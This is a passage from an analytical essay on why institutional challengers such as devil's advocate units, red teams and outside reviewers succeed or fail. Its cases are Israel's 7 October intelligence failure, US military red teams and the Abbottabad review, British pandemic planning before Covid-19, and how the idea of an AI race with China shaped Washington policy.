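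Tamir Hayman, who led Aman from 2018 to 2021, turned the unit into a civilian body. The idea behind it remained popular. A later head of Aman wrote the introduction to the book about it and gave its authors his 2022 award for creative thinking.

### The belief that Hamas was deterred

By 2023 Israeli leaders had a new conception. They believed that Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, wanted calm so that it could govern and improve the economy, and that it was too weak to mount a large attack. There was evidence for this. Hamas had stayed out of recent fighting between Israel and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that Hamas even gave Israel intelligence about that group in May 2023, and describes this as deliberate deception.

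The belief was also convenient because it supported the government's policy of letting Qatari money into Gaza and allowed the army to move troops to the West Bank, where settlers wanted protection. Intelligence collection followed the same priorities. After Hamas fired thousands of rockets in 2021, Aman concentrated on rockets, which left three people in the army's Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground forces. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* reports that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, stopped covering Gaza at night and at weekends. Like the nuclear planners who measured only blast, Israel was collecting less and less of the evidence that could have shown its assumption was wrong.

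More than a year before the attack, Israel had obtained a detailed Hamas plan for a mass assault, code-named Jericho Wall. Senior officers dismissed it as an aspiration because they thought Hamas could send at most a few dozen fighters across the border. Hanauer and Connell list several later warnings and the responses to them.

| Who gave the warning in 2023 | What they reported | What happened |
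|---|---|---|
| "V.", a non-commissioned officer in Unit 8200 | Hamas was rehearsing the Jericho Wall plan | A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded "imaginary" |
| Young women conscripts watching the border | Men with maps were inspecting the fence and digging near it, at first once or twice a week and later almost constantly | Superiors said they were farmers, and a commander threatened one sentry with a court-martial |
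| Mid-ranking analysts, early September | Attempts to breach the fence showed that Hamas was willing to escalate | Southern Command's top intelligence officer said, "It's not going to happen" |
| Authors of a Gaza Division border analysis, late September | Six Hamas battalions were holding weekly drills | The division's intelligence officer stressed how Hamas gained from calm |
| The devil's advocate unit, 21–27 September | Hamas would soon start a confrontation | Senior officers received the warning but did not change their assessment |

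The unit's head sent papers to senior officials on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an intelligence branch meeting on the 26th and briefed the head of Aman, Major General Aharon Haliva, on the 27th. The unit's head argued that Hamas had strategic reasons to act, because it wanted to stop Israel and Saudi Arabia from normalizing relations and its rival, the Palestinian Authority, from recovering. Hamas attacked on 7 October, killing about 1,200 people and taking 251 hostages.

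These warnings would have been stronger together. The devil's advocate unit could explain why Hamas would want to fight, V. had evidence that Hamas was practising a particular plan, and the sentries saw activity increasing at the fence. Wagner finds it unclear whether the unit ever saw the reports from V. and the sentries. If it did not, Aman had created something like a hidden profile, with nobody responsible for combining the parts.

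### Conflicting accounts of the warnings

Reports of the unit's size differ. Hanauer and Connell count one civilian employee and a few reservists, and the Cipher Brief article mentions a handful of staff. Wagner repeats an Aman officer's claim that the supposed department was a single person whose work was rarely discussed seriously. Part of the difference may come from whether reservists are counted.

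A more important disagreement is over what the unit predicted. According to the Cipher Brief article, the unit warned that Hamas would soon attack, and senior officials ignored it. But Wagner reports that the unit expected shootings and attempted kidnappings, not an attack on the scale of what happened. Hanauer and Connell rely on the same Channel 12 television report as Wagner for much of their account, so the two accounts are not independent. Most likely, the unit was right about Hamas's intentions but did not foresee how large the attack would be, so even an officer who fully accepted its argument might have prepared only for a kidnapping.

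Similar disputes exist higher up. Egypt's intelligence chief said he personally warned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ten days before the attack that something big was coming, but Netanyahu's office denied it. Hanauer and Connell write that Shin Bet collected little of note about Hamas's plans. Yet Channel 12 reported that a Shin Bet informant passed on accurate information, including the date, two months before the attack, and that the agency set it aside because the informant was new. Wagner suspects that whoever leaked the early stories chose them to keep attention on the army and away from politicians.

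Official inquiries have since settled some of these questions. In February 2025 the army published the main findings of its own investigations, which confirmed that Aman had known about Hamas's plans for years and had thought them unrealistic. The following month Shin Bet admitted that it had received versions of the plan in 2018 and 2022 and had not treated them as a real threat. However, it denied having underestimated Hamas and partly blamed the government's policy of preserving quiet. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman, which had reviewed the army's investigations, found several of them inadequate and concluded that Israel had exceptionally good intelligence but failed to act on it.

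In the first two inquiries, institutions investigated themselves, and Turgeman's panel reported to the army's chief. None of them had authority to examine the cabinet. In June 2025, the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* described Israel's attempt to learn from the attack as just beginning.

### Would a stronger unit have helped?

Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of staff could have persuaded leaders so committed to their assumption. In the early hours of 7 October, the army's chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, had just learned that dozens of Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards. He asked Aman to review its information without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. This was the first known request from a senior officer for a sceptical look at the intelligence on Gaza, and it came only a few hours before Hamas attacked.

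Halevi's request also shows that officers could have responded to a warning without fully believing it. Suppose the unit's September papers should have raised the estimated chance of a mass attack that autumn from an invented 1% to 4%. At 4%, a general might still have sent battalions to the West Bank, which had dangers of its own. But a 4% chance of losing a thousand lives means forty expected deaths, which would easily have justified listening to Hamas at weekends again or asking someone to compare its drills with the captured plan. Either step would have produced more evidence for raising or lowering the estimate.

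Wagner wants Israel to train all its analysts in structured techniques, as do Hanauer and Connell. Israeli intelligence has generally avoided these techniques in favour of intuition and experience. The experiments on them give only weak support for such training. Wagner's other proposal, which addresses the problem more directly, would require anyone who discounts a warning like V.'s to record why, state the assumptions they relied on and set a date for rechecking them.

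### American versions before 2003

The surprise attack of 1973 led William Colby, the CIA's director, to propose a devil's advocate for the American agencies too. According to Marchio, General Daniel Graham, who later joined Team B, had a member of his staff play the role at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974 and thought the experiment worth continuing. That November, his colleagues produced a study based mainly on interviews with the managers who would have to work with such an office.

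Most of the managers opposed it. They thought analysts should argue out their differences while drafting, long before a separate office saw the paper. Some said playing a role drove people to extreme positions, because everyone knew they were acting. One asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a second opinion that the agencies did not believe. According to the study, managers were generally most willing to accept the versions least likely to have a real effect. No permanent office resulted, and Team B followed in 1976 as a single exercise.

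The CIA created a standing group, the Red Cell, within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. George Tenet, then the agency's director, wanted a few people to write speculative papers that ordinary analysts would not. Two of these papers leaked in 2010. One was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism, an unusual question for the CIA. The other was about how to keep the French and German publics behind the war in Afghanistan. In it, the Red Cell questioned the belief that voters would stay indifferent but took for granted that allied troops should remain. The Red Cell had existed for about a year when the intelligence agencies wrote their estimate on Iraqi weapons, but the agencies still did not test their main assumption.

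### The Pentagon's red teams

In September 2003 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the secretary of defense, reviewed the military's experience with red teams. *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) used the term for both people who played an enemy and people who challenged a plan's assumptions. It called the record "mixed at best". Red teams failed when they did not take the job seriously, when the bureaucracy captured them, or when they were so remote from decisions that they became just another outside critic. Leaking their findings could also destroy the trust of the people they advised. The board thought that an organisation's culture might matter most, and that the organisations that most needed a red team often had a culture hostile to one.

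The best example in the report was a Navy programme, then about thirty years old, that looked for ways an enemy might find American missile submarines. It had steady funding, capable staff and access to submarine details. It reported to a senior official outside the submarine programme who had the power to fix the problems it found. Its work also concerned physics and engineering, where a challenger can often prove a point, which had also helped the technical panels in the Team B exercise.

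Even a successful demonstration could have little effect. The missile defence agency asked small groups of young officers and engineers, who had no access to secret information, to design ways to defeat its system. They built several devices that worked in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the programme had much influence on missile defence. In Millennium Challenge, a large military experiment in 2002, the officer commanding the enemy side was promised some freedom to act. He complained about how the organisers ran it, and the board agreed that the way they arranged events prevented free play.

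The Army was already concerned about its planning for Iraq, where commanders had overestimated the Iraqi security forces and had not foreseen how removing members of Saddam Hussein's party from public jobs would feed an insurgency. In 2004 it founded a school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, to teach planners how to recognise biases and test assumptions. Within ten years many of the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or a specialised field, had red teams. Gerber recounts that official planning doctrine later encouraged commanders to use these teams even as they were losing funding and staff. The Army closed the school in 2021 without naming a successor. Many commands kept "red cells" that imitate an enemy but gave up the standing teams that examined the commands' own reasoning.

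The two activities find different faults. In a war game, a plan that depends on an ally's army can succeed against every enemy move because the organisers have made it a rule that the army will fight, and only someone who questions that rule will find the weakness.

### Afghanistan and Syria at Central Command

Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team at Central Command, which covers the Middle East and was then running the war in Afghanistan. By 2013 the command's plans rested on the assumptions that Afghan forces could protect their government from the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Syria's civil war would soon bring down President Bashar al-Assad. The red team questioned both, arguing that the Afghan forces might not be capable enough and that Assad might last longer than expected.

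The planners agreed with the red team that these things could happen, but their plans changed little. They had no clear way to develop a formal contingency plan unless somebody ordered one, and no incentive to complicate work that was already difficult. No rule required them to show the alternatives to decision-makers, so they could keep their plans without refuting the red team.

The Afghan government fell to the Taliban in August 2021, and Assad held on until December 2024. Both challenges therefore look good in retrospect, although the team had raised possibilities rather than made dated forecasts. Better contingency plans might not have saved the Afghan government, since presidents and allies made many of the important decisions. An order to prepare for the collapse of Afghan forces might still have given later commanders a more useful starting point.

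Gerber wants a duty to reply like the one in Directive 203, and also a requirement to present the red team's findings to the commander. Gerber would keep permanent teams only at headquarters that plan continuously for complicated wars, and rely on outside reviews or trained planners elsewhere. Busy officers object that constant questioning slows the work and damages cooperation. Gerber answers that a false assumption discovered during a war wastes much more time. This is true of assumptions that are false and important, but a team also spends time questioning the many that are sound.

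### The review before the Abbottabad raid

In April 2011, President Barack Obama had to decide whether to send troops into Pakistan to raid a house in Abbottabad where Osama bin Laden might be living. Nobody had a photograph of him there. The CIA had followed a courier to the compound and seen a tall man who walked in the yard but never left. Some of the analysts who had built the case were as much as 95% sure the man was bin Laden. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put the figure at 60% and told Obama that the circumstantial case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction had been stronger.

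Michael Leiter, who led the National Counterterrorism Center, asked a small team that had not worked on the case to do a last review in about two days. The team considered whether the house might belong to another fugitive, or whether bin Laden had once lived there and moved on. None of the alternatives seemed to fit better than the CIA's explanation, but the reviewers were less confident in it, with estimates ranging from about 40% to 60%. Leiter reported this to the president and his senior advisers on 28 April. Obama approved the raid the next day, and American troops found and killed bin Laden.

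The challenge reached the right person in time, but it is hard to tell whether it affected the decision. If a president thought a raid was worth its risks whenever the chance of finding the target was above 35%, lowering the estimate from 80% to 50% would not change the order. Obama has said that he regarded the odds as roughly even, and he later complained that the percentages disguised uncertainty without giving him more useful information. George Carver, a senior CIA official, had raised much the same worry in 1974, that a devil's advocate would confuse policymakers. The review did make it harder to present the raid as a near certainty, however, and Obama knew when he ordered it that the house might hold someone else.

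### What gave a challenge influence

Access to the top was not enough. The Israeli unit could write to senior officials and brief the head of Aman in person, and it did both within a week. But Haliva had no decision to make about its papers, and according to the officer Wagner quotes, he tended to resist opinions that went against his own. The Abbottabad reviewers answered a question the president had to settle within days. They were also challenging an estimate, whereas the Israeli unit was challenging a policy the government had followed for years and based its deployments on.

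Timing also explains some of the difference. The Defense Science Board warned that leaders usually call for red teams after they have spent too much to change course easily, though heavy criticism early on can kill a promising idea. Central Command revised its plans continuously, so it never reached an obvious moment to reconsider them. Gerber therefore suggests reviewing the main assumptions at every update.

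A duty to reply might have helped both Central Command and Aman, because a written reason gives the next reader something to check. The Jericho Wall plan was dismissed because Hamas lacked the capability to carry it out. Once six battalions were drilling every week, somebody could have asked whether that was still true. However, the duty would not force anyone to think, and an officer could have written that Hamas was deterred and considered the matter closed.

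The challengers' standing also mattered, and it depended on more than rank. Sentries who watched the same stretch of fence every shift knew better than anyone what was normal there, but they were young, female and at the bottom of a military hierarchy. The devil's advocate had a title and the right to be heard, but hardly any staff to investigate what others had seen. Experiments on assigned and authentic dissent suggest that V., who believed the warning, should have been more effective than an official contrarian. But sincerity did not help V. either, so Israel's problem was not only that its official contrarian was assigned to disagree.

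It is hard to say how often such offices succeed. Former members wrote much of the literature on them, and they are more likely to remember the warnings that events confirmed. Gerber describes two challenges that now look wise, but the Central Command team must have raised others. Bin Laden's death made the Abbottabad review famous. If the raid had found an empty house, the same review might have become an example of analysts failing to stop a mistake. The record can also understate the offices' success, because a plan that an office quietly improved stays secret and produces no disaster to investigate.

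A fair test would count all of an office's challenges over several years, including the wrong ones, and compare what happened to the plans with what happened to plans in similar commands without such an office. In 2003 the Defense Science Board recommended that military colleges study how to do red teaming better. In 2026 Gerber was still asking the Pentagon to find out which kinds of red team work.

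## British pandemic planning before 2020

In July 2024 the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 recommended red teams for civil emergencies. In *Module 1 report* (2024), the inquiry's chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic and that ministers had seen too narrow a range of scientific opinion and policy options. The case is unusually well documented because Hallett could compel people to give evidence.

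### A strategy for influenza

When Covid-19 arrived in January 2020, the UK's only pandemic strategy was the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*. The department wrote it after the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments adopted it. Planners were to assume that half the population might fall ill and that, without effective treatment, 2.5% of the sick would die. With the UK's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean about 837,500 deaths (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025).

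According to the strategy, such a virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain abroad or on arrival, and local measures could not be relied on even to buy time. The government would therefore advise the sick to stay at home, encourage everyone else to carry on with normal life and keep legal restrictions as a last resort. Hallett points out that a country "well prepared" in this sense was ready to manage hundreds of thousands of deaths but not to prevent them.

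The UK influenza pandemic preparedness strategy was meant to be adapted if another disease appeared, such as SARS, a coronavirus infection that had spread to many countries in 2003. People described this idea as "ready for flu, ready for anything". But nobody updated the strategy before 2020. The Department of Health commissioned new evidence on antiviral drugs, mass gatherings, masks and school closures, but its *Review of the evidence base underpinning the UK influenza pandemic preparedness strategy* considered them only for influenza.

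### How the assumption spread

Local and central planners were also meant to use one set of assumptions, to avoid confusion. This was sensible, but it meant that they all overlooked the same things.

The government's secret risk assessments contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In 2014 one was an influenza pandemic that killed 750,000 people, and the other was a new disease that killed 200. In 2019 the figures were 820,000 and 200. The assessments included no scenario for a new disease other than influenza that spread as widely as pandemic influenza. Covid-19, which had killed more than 225,000 people in the UK by June 2023, was such a disease.

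The smaller scenario came from the SARS outbreak. In 2013 an expert committee advised that a new infection of this kind was likely, but said it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. Hallett thinks the health department then made a significant error by using SARS as its only model. As with the Iraq estimate, the people who relied on the judgment did not get a proper sense of how uncertain it was.

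In the smaller scenario, contact tracing brought the outbreak under control, but the influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effects were hard to predict. Mark Walport, the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that officials used the risk assessment only patchily to guide prevention. He raised the point twice more in 2014 and felt he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

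Officials planned for the two scenarios separately. Hallett received no adequate explanation of why, though frame lock-in may have contributed. After the Ebola epidemic of 2013–2016, the health service set up four two-bed centres for dangerous airborne infections. Public Health England, the agency responsible for controlling outbreaks, planned to test and trace a few hundred people. The specialists who knew how to trace and isolate patients therefore prepared for small outbreaks, while those preparing for large ones assumed that the virus would spread anyway.

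Stockpiling followed the same pattern. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the government's vaccination committee, told the Inquiry that as far as he knew the department had never asked it about vaccines or stockpiles for a pandemic other than influenza. The country had a store of protective equipment. The department's most senior official said that it never ran out nationally, but that some places had shortages and staff had to use the wrong kind.

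### Two exercises and a lost request

In February 2016 officials held Exercise Alice, a rehearsal for an outbreak of MERS, a deadly coronavirus disease that had struck South Korean hospitals the year before. The scenario involved 50 confirmed cases and about 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined some 17,000 people, and agreed on 12 actions. These included a briefing on the South Korean outbreak, a plan for expanding diagnostic testing and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. Hallett found that the health department never assigned the actions to anyone. It did not complete the briefing or the comparison, and it paused its research into East Asian quarantine methods to free staff for other work.

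Exercise Cygnus, that October, simulated an influenza pandemic and was much larger, with more than 950 participants. The organisers set it in the seventh week of the pandemic, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early. The main finding was that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic.

Ministers asked for some of the missing options in February 2017. At a committee meeting attended by the prime minister, Theresa May, they agreed that officials should consider asking non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics and look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. The officials' April work plan included none of these. It covered triage in hospitals, social care, excess deaths and staff absence, which are the right subjects if the virus is bound to spread.

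The ministerial committee never met again. The board carrying out the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while officials prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. By June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons from Cygnus was still incomplete. Brexit and staff shortages explain much of the delay, but the ministers' three requests had disappeared well before the board stopped meeting.

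### Advisers who waited to be asked

Many British scientists knew that coronaviruses were dangerous, but the advisory system gave them little opportunity to act on that knowledge. Peter Horby, who led the advisory group on new respiratory viruses from 2018, told the Inquiry that the health department largely decided what the group discussed. Wendy Barclay, a member, said that these topics left no time to consider the unexpected. She had assumed that other committees were discussing the wider questions. Jonathan Van-Tam, the group's previous chair, defended the arrangement, arguing that an advisory committee should keep to its brief.

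Chris Whitty, who became England's chief medical officer in 2019, said he would have been very surprised if, between emergencies, a scientific committee had raised something as drastic as lockdown without a senior politician asking about it. But ministers were unlikely to ask about options that nobody had shown them. Oliver Letwin, a Cabinet Office minister until 2016, thought he should have asked whether the experts had "asked the right questions", since an amateur could not judge their answers.

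Hallett also found that the committees were weighted towards biomedical science and had no comparable experts on the economy or society. The Treasury had no plan for a population that stayed at home for months. George Osborne, the chancellor until 2016, said that as far as he knew, no other Western treasury had one either.

Many advisory groups gave ministers a consensus view. Whitty said these views usually described a range of possibilities, and that it would be unhelpful to ask a minister to choose between rival scientific opinions during an emergency. Hallett accepts that this may be true in an emergency, but thinks ministers have time to hear the disagreements beforehand. During Exercise Cygnus, officials asked Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, to approve emptying every intensive care bed in the country to save more lives overall. He refused, and officials had to write new rules for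 making such decisions.

The report concludes that advisers did not have enough freedom to dissent. Most of the evidence for this concerns narrow remits, not pressure on people who disagreed. Sally Davies, the chief medical officer from 2010 to 2019, could not recall a debate about including other diseases in the 2011 strategy. Whitty suggested that committees spend about a fifth of their time on questions the government has not asked, which would address the problem of narrow remits quite directly.

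### What planners could have known

Several of the missing options had already been used abroad or proposed in Britain, so they do not depend on hindsight.

| Option | What was known before 2020 | What happened in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale testing | South Korea built a network of public and private laboratories after MERS | Public Health England took no steps to prepare extra laboratory capacity |
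| Mass quarantine | South Korea had used it in 2015 | The health department put its research on hold |
| Border measures | Britain had screened travellers for Ebola | A plan for quarantine facilities at ports, agreed in November 2019, was unfinished |
| Early suppression | A British report in 2005 found that tracing and isolation had controlled SARS without a vaccine | The 2011 strategy did not mention suppression |

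In early 2020 South Korea and Taiwan quickly expanded testing and isolated people who might spread the virus. Taiwan also restricted travel early. British ministers had discussed asking some people to stay at home, but Osborne said that nobody had thought a full national lockdown possible until China imposed one.

The British planners have a good case. Influenza had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, and experts throughout the West considered it the greatest threat. SARS had infected about 8,100 people worldwide, with only one confirmed case in Britain. Unlike Covid-19, it did not spread widely among people without symptoms, so the methods that ended SARS might have failed against another virus. South Korea and Taiwan had suffered serious outbreaks, which gave them a stronger reason to pay for spare capacity. In 2011 the European Union's disease agency, ECDC, suggested in *First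 post-2009 national pandemic plan published in Europe* that the British draft might be the first in Europe to use the lessons of swine flu. Hallett agrees that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale.

Officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, with up to 750,000 deaths, which gives 22,500 expected deaths a year in the worst case. This justifies putting influenza first, but not leaving out other diseases. A pandemic of another disease that was a tenth as likely and just as deadly would still account for 2,250 expected deaths a year, about eleven times the toll in the small-outbreak scenario, even if such an outbreak happened every year.

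The failure to consider prevention is harder to excuse, because prevention mattered for influenza too. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, called this failure a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong virus. He had an interest in blaming the doctrine he inherited, since he had held the post since July 2018 without changing the strategy. Like the nuclear planners with fire, the pandemic planners did too little research to know whether containment would work. Had they studied it, they might reasonably have concluded that it would fail, because influenza tends to pass from person to person faster than SARS did, which leaves less time to trace contacts.

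### Was it groupthink?

Many witnesses, including Hunt, Osborne, Davies, Whitty and the former prime minister David Cameron, blamed groupthink. This explanation was convenient for people who had been in charge because it spread responsibility widely. Hallett thought groupthink was part of the problem and affected ministers and officials as well as scientists, but she mainly blamed the leaders of the responsible organisations. She identified three widely shared but mistaken beliefs: that the country was well prepared, that preparing for influenza was enough, and that planners did not need to examine in advance how to slow a pandemic.

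Two witnesses rejected the diagnosis of groupthink. One, Claas Kirchhelle, an expert on public health structures, thought the weaknesses were well known and officials had failed to act on the warnings. The history of Exercise Alice supports his view. Janis's theory also fits poorly because it concerns close-knit groups, and Barclay did not know what the other committees were discussing. The committees' narrow remits and shared framing of the problem explain more of the weaknesses than groupthink does.

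Praise from abroad made the consensus look better supported than it was. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked Britain second for preparedness, and first for responding rapidly to an epidemic and limiting its spread. But such a ranking is weak evidence if the people who compile it share the assumptions of those they assess.

Two House of Commons committees had already blamed groupthink in October 2021, in their joint report *Coronavirus: Lessons Learned to Date*. They too found that planning had focused too heavily on influenza and neglected East Asian experience. They paid more attention to the first weeks of 2020, when ministers and their scientific advisers agreed on slowing the virus instead of stopping it. Hunt chaired one of the committees, although he had been responsible for the 2011 strategy for nearly six years. He later told the Inquiry that he could not recall anyone advising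 him to update it.

The Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, dealt with decisions during the pandemic. It judged the response "too little, too late" and found that the failure to act sooner could have caused more than 20,000 deaths (Dunton, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). Better planning might have led to faster action, but that estimate measures the effect of the delay, not the harm done by the 2011 strategy.

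### Red teams from outside government

Hallett recommended that all four UK governments use red teams from outside the civil service to challenge their emergency plans and the advice behind them. She said the teams should include specialists and people with no knowledge of the subject who are good at critical thinking, and that ministers should hear their views. Officials had already used similar challenge groups to help with the risk assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019, but members of at least one group had little say in what they examined.

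In January 2025 the UK Government (2025) broadly agreed with the report's recommendations. It promised to strengthen its central red-teaming and tell departments more clearly when to use it. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* pointed out that the government did not mention bringing in outsiders. That April, the Cabinet Office (2025) told the Inquiry in a letter that a wider review would consider how to add independent scrutiny.

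The UK Government (2025) said in a progress report that summer that it planned a red-team pilot for autumn 2025 and a broader service, led by the Government Office for Science, for autumn 2026. The Cabinet Office and the departments responsible for each risk would use the service case by case, so officials could decide whether anyone tested their own plans. Expert panels had already begun to challenge the national risk assessment, and the government had recruited economists for the next round. A red team might have noticed in 2017 that officials had dropped the ministers' requests, but only if it had stayed involved after the exercise ended.

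A new strategy replaced the 2011 one in March 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Responding to a UK flu pandemic*. The UK Government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* promises stocks of protective equipment and a greater ability to test the whole population. The new strategy uses early findings from Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise planned for autumn 2025. ADPH's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026) gives winter 2026 as the date for the full report on that exercise.

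## The idea of an AI race with China in Washington

British officials had one idea of the next pandemic and wrote one kind of plan for it. Officials of both parties in Washington have agreed that the United States is in an AI race with China, but they have used that idea to defend opposite policies. The Biden administration cited the race as a reason to keep advanced chips from China. The second Trump administration at first cited it as a reason to sell American technology abroad and remove rules at home. Nobody knows yet how the competition will turn out, so the case is better evidence of how a shared idea affects the options officials consider than of whether the idea was right.

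The fullest history of the idea is Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on a longer paper that its author wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks. The article names the foundation and its grantees among those who promoted the idea, though readers may suspect a publication with such a funder of playing down the race, which people often cite as a reason not to slow AI down.

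### From China's 2017 plan to the chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS soon compared the AI competition with China to the space race in a sponsored magazine article. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do roughly any mental task a person can. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch. In 2018, at a Senate hearing after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

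Objections began almost as early. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, cites a 2018 paper in which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that both an AI race and talk of one carried risks. The review argued that either the race or the talk would make precautions and cooperation less likely.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not ready to compete. It recommended increasing the Pentagon's AI spending fivefold and tightening export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

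Several people link the commission to the controls. WIRED traced the key work on the controls to a few officials who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had worked for the commission and had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers. Open Philanthropy funded CSET, the research organisation RAND, and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

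These jobs, grants and recommendations are documented, but the claim that the money changed what officials believed is an inference. Transformer writes only that this cluster of people and foundations appears to have shaped the administration's thinking. Officials who already worried about China and AGI may have sought out institutions that shared the concern. In that case, the funding would explain why they were involved in making policy, but not why they held the view.

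### Two ideas of winning

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, three ideas became popular in policy circles around the Biden administration. AGI would come soon, it would come suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", or lasting dominance. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, and America and its allies controlled the supply. If that lead would be permanent, delaying China even briefly would justify large sacrifices, so denying it chips seemed an obvious policy. Axios reporters later wrote that senior Biden officials had privately told them every move aimed to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch".

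People outside government made similar arguments. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described a coalition of democracies that would scale up AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. He credited the strategy to a RAND draft. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electrical power. He then started a hedge fund, now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

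On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which required companies to report on safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Biden's order had hamstrung American companies. Several of Trump's officials doubted that AGI was near. If it isn't, there is less reason to deny China chips. Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on "the American technology stack". The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance".

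| | Biden administration | Trump administration in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What winning meant | Reaching AGI before China | Getting most of the world to use American AI |
| Advanced chips | Keep them from China | Export them widely, and better that China depends on American chips than builds its own |
| Rules for American companies | Some safety reporting | As few as possible, including at state level |
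| What became harder to propose | Selling China advanced chips, or agreeing with it to limit development | New safety rules at home, or shared rules with other countries |

The 2025 version did not last. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost support in Washington in November 2026 after press reports linked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. According to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary reposted from Fortune, Huang testified that he had not thought she was a spy and that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Nvidia's board dismissed Huang but reinstated him 11 days later, after hearing from senior government officials.

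A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November closes a route around the controls. Data centres abroad now need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Congress is going further, and by early December its leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

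Supporters of these limits also cite the race with China. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) write that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while protecting loopholes for China. Within two years, people had used the same premise to argue both for selling chips to China and for banning the sales.

### Proposals that met the race argument

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill requiring companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the technology industry sought a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes a lobbyist who said that a state-by-state system would "only slow us down" against China. It also quotes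 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who said of military AI that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where a system does not do what people intend.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often linked lightly regulated AI with American values, and senators then did the same. One company head urged senators not to adopt the regulations that China had put in place. That is hard to reconcile with the other common argument, that American rules would let China win because China has no such rules.

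China regulates AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive who worked on AI in China and the United States, says that Chinese regulators have checked 700 or 800 models before release. Some of this is censorship, since the models must "uphold core socialist values" (Drexel 2026, *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*). The checks are therefore not a precedent for the tests in SB 1047, but they show that a country can require approval before release and still stay close to the frontier.

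Agreements with China were even harder to propose. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, and conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Drexel, who works at the conservative Hudson Institute and is a harsh critic of Beijing, says policy specialists usually dismiss the idea of international controls. He thinks its advocates are partly to blame because they have been naive about what the two governments would accept. The race also discouraged people in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. One Chinese participant said its first line made things very hard for people there who wanted safety guardrails.

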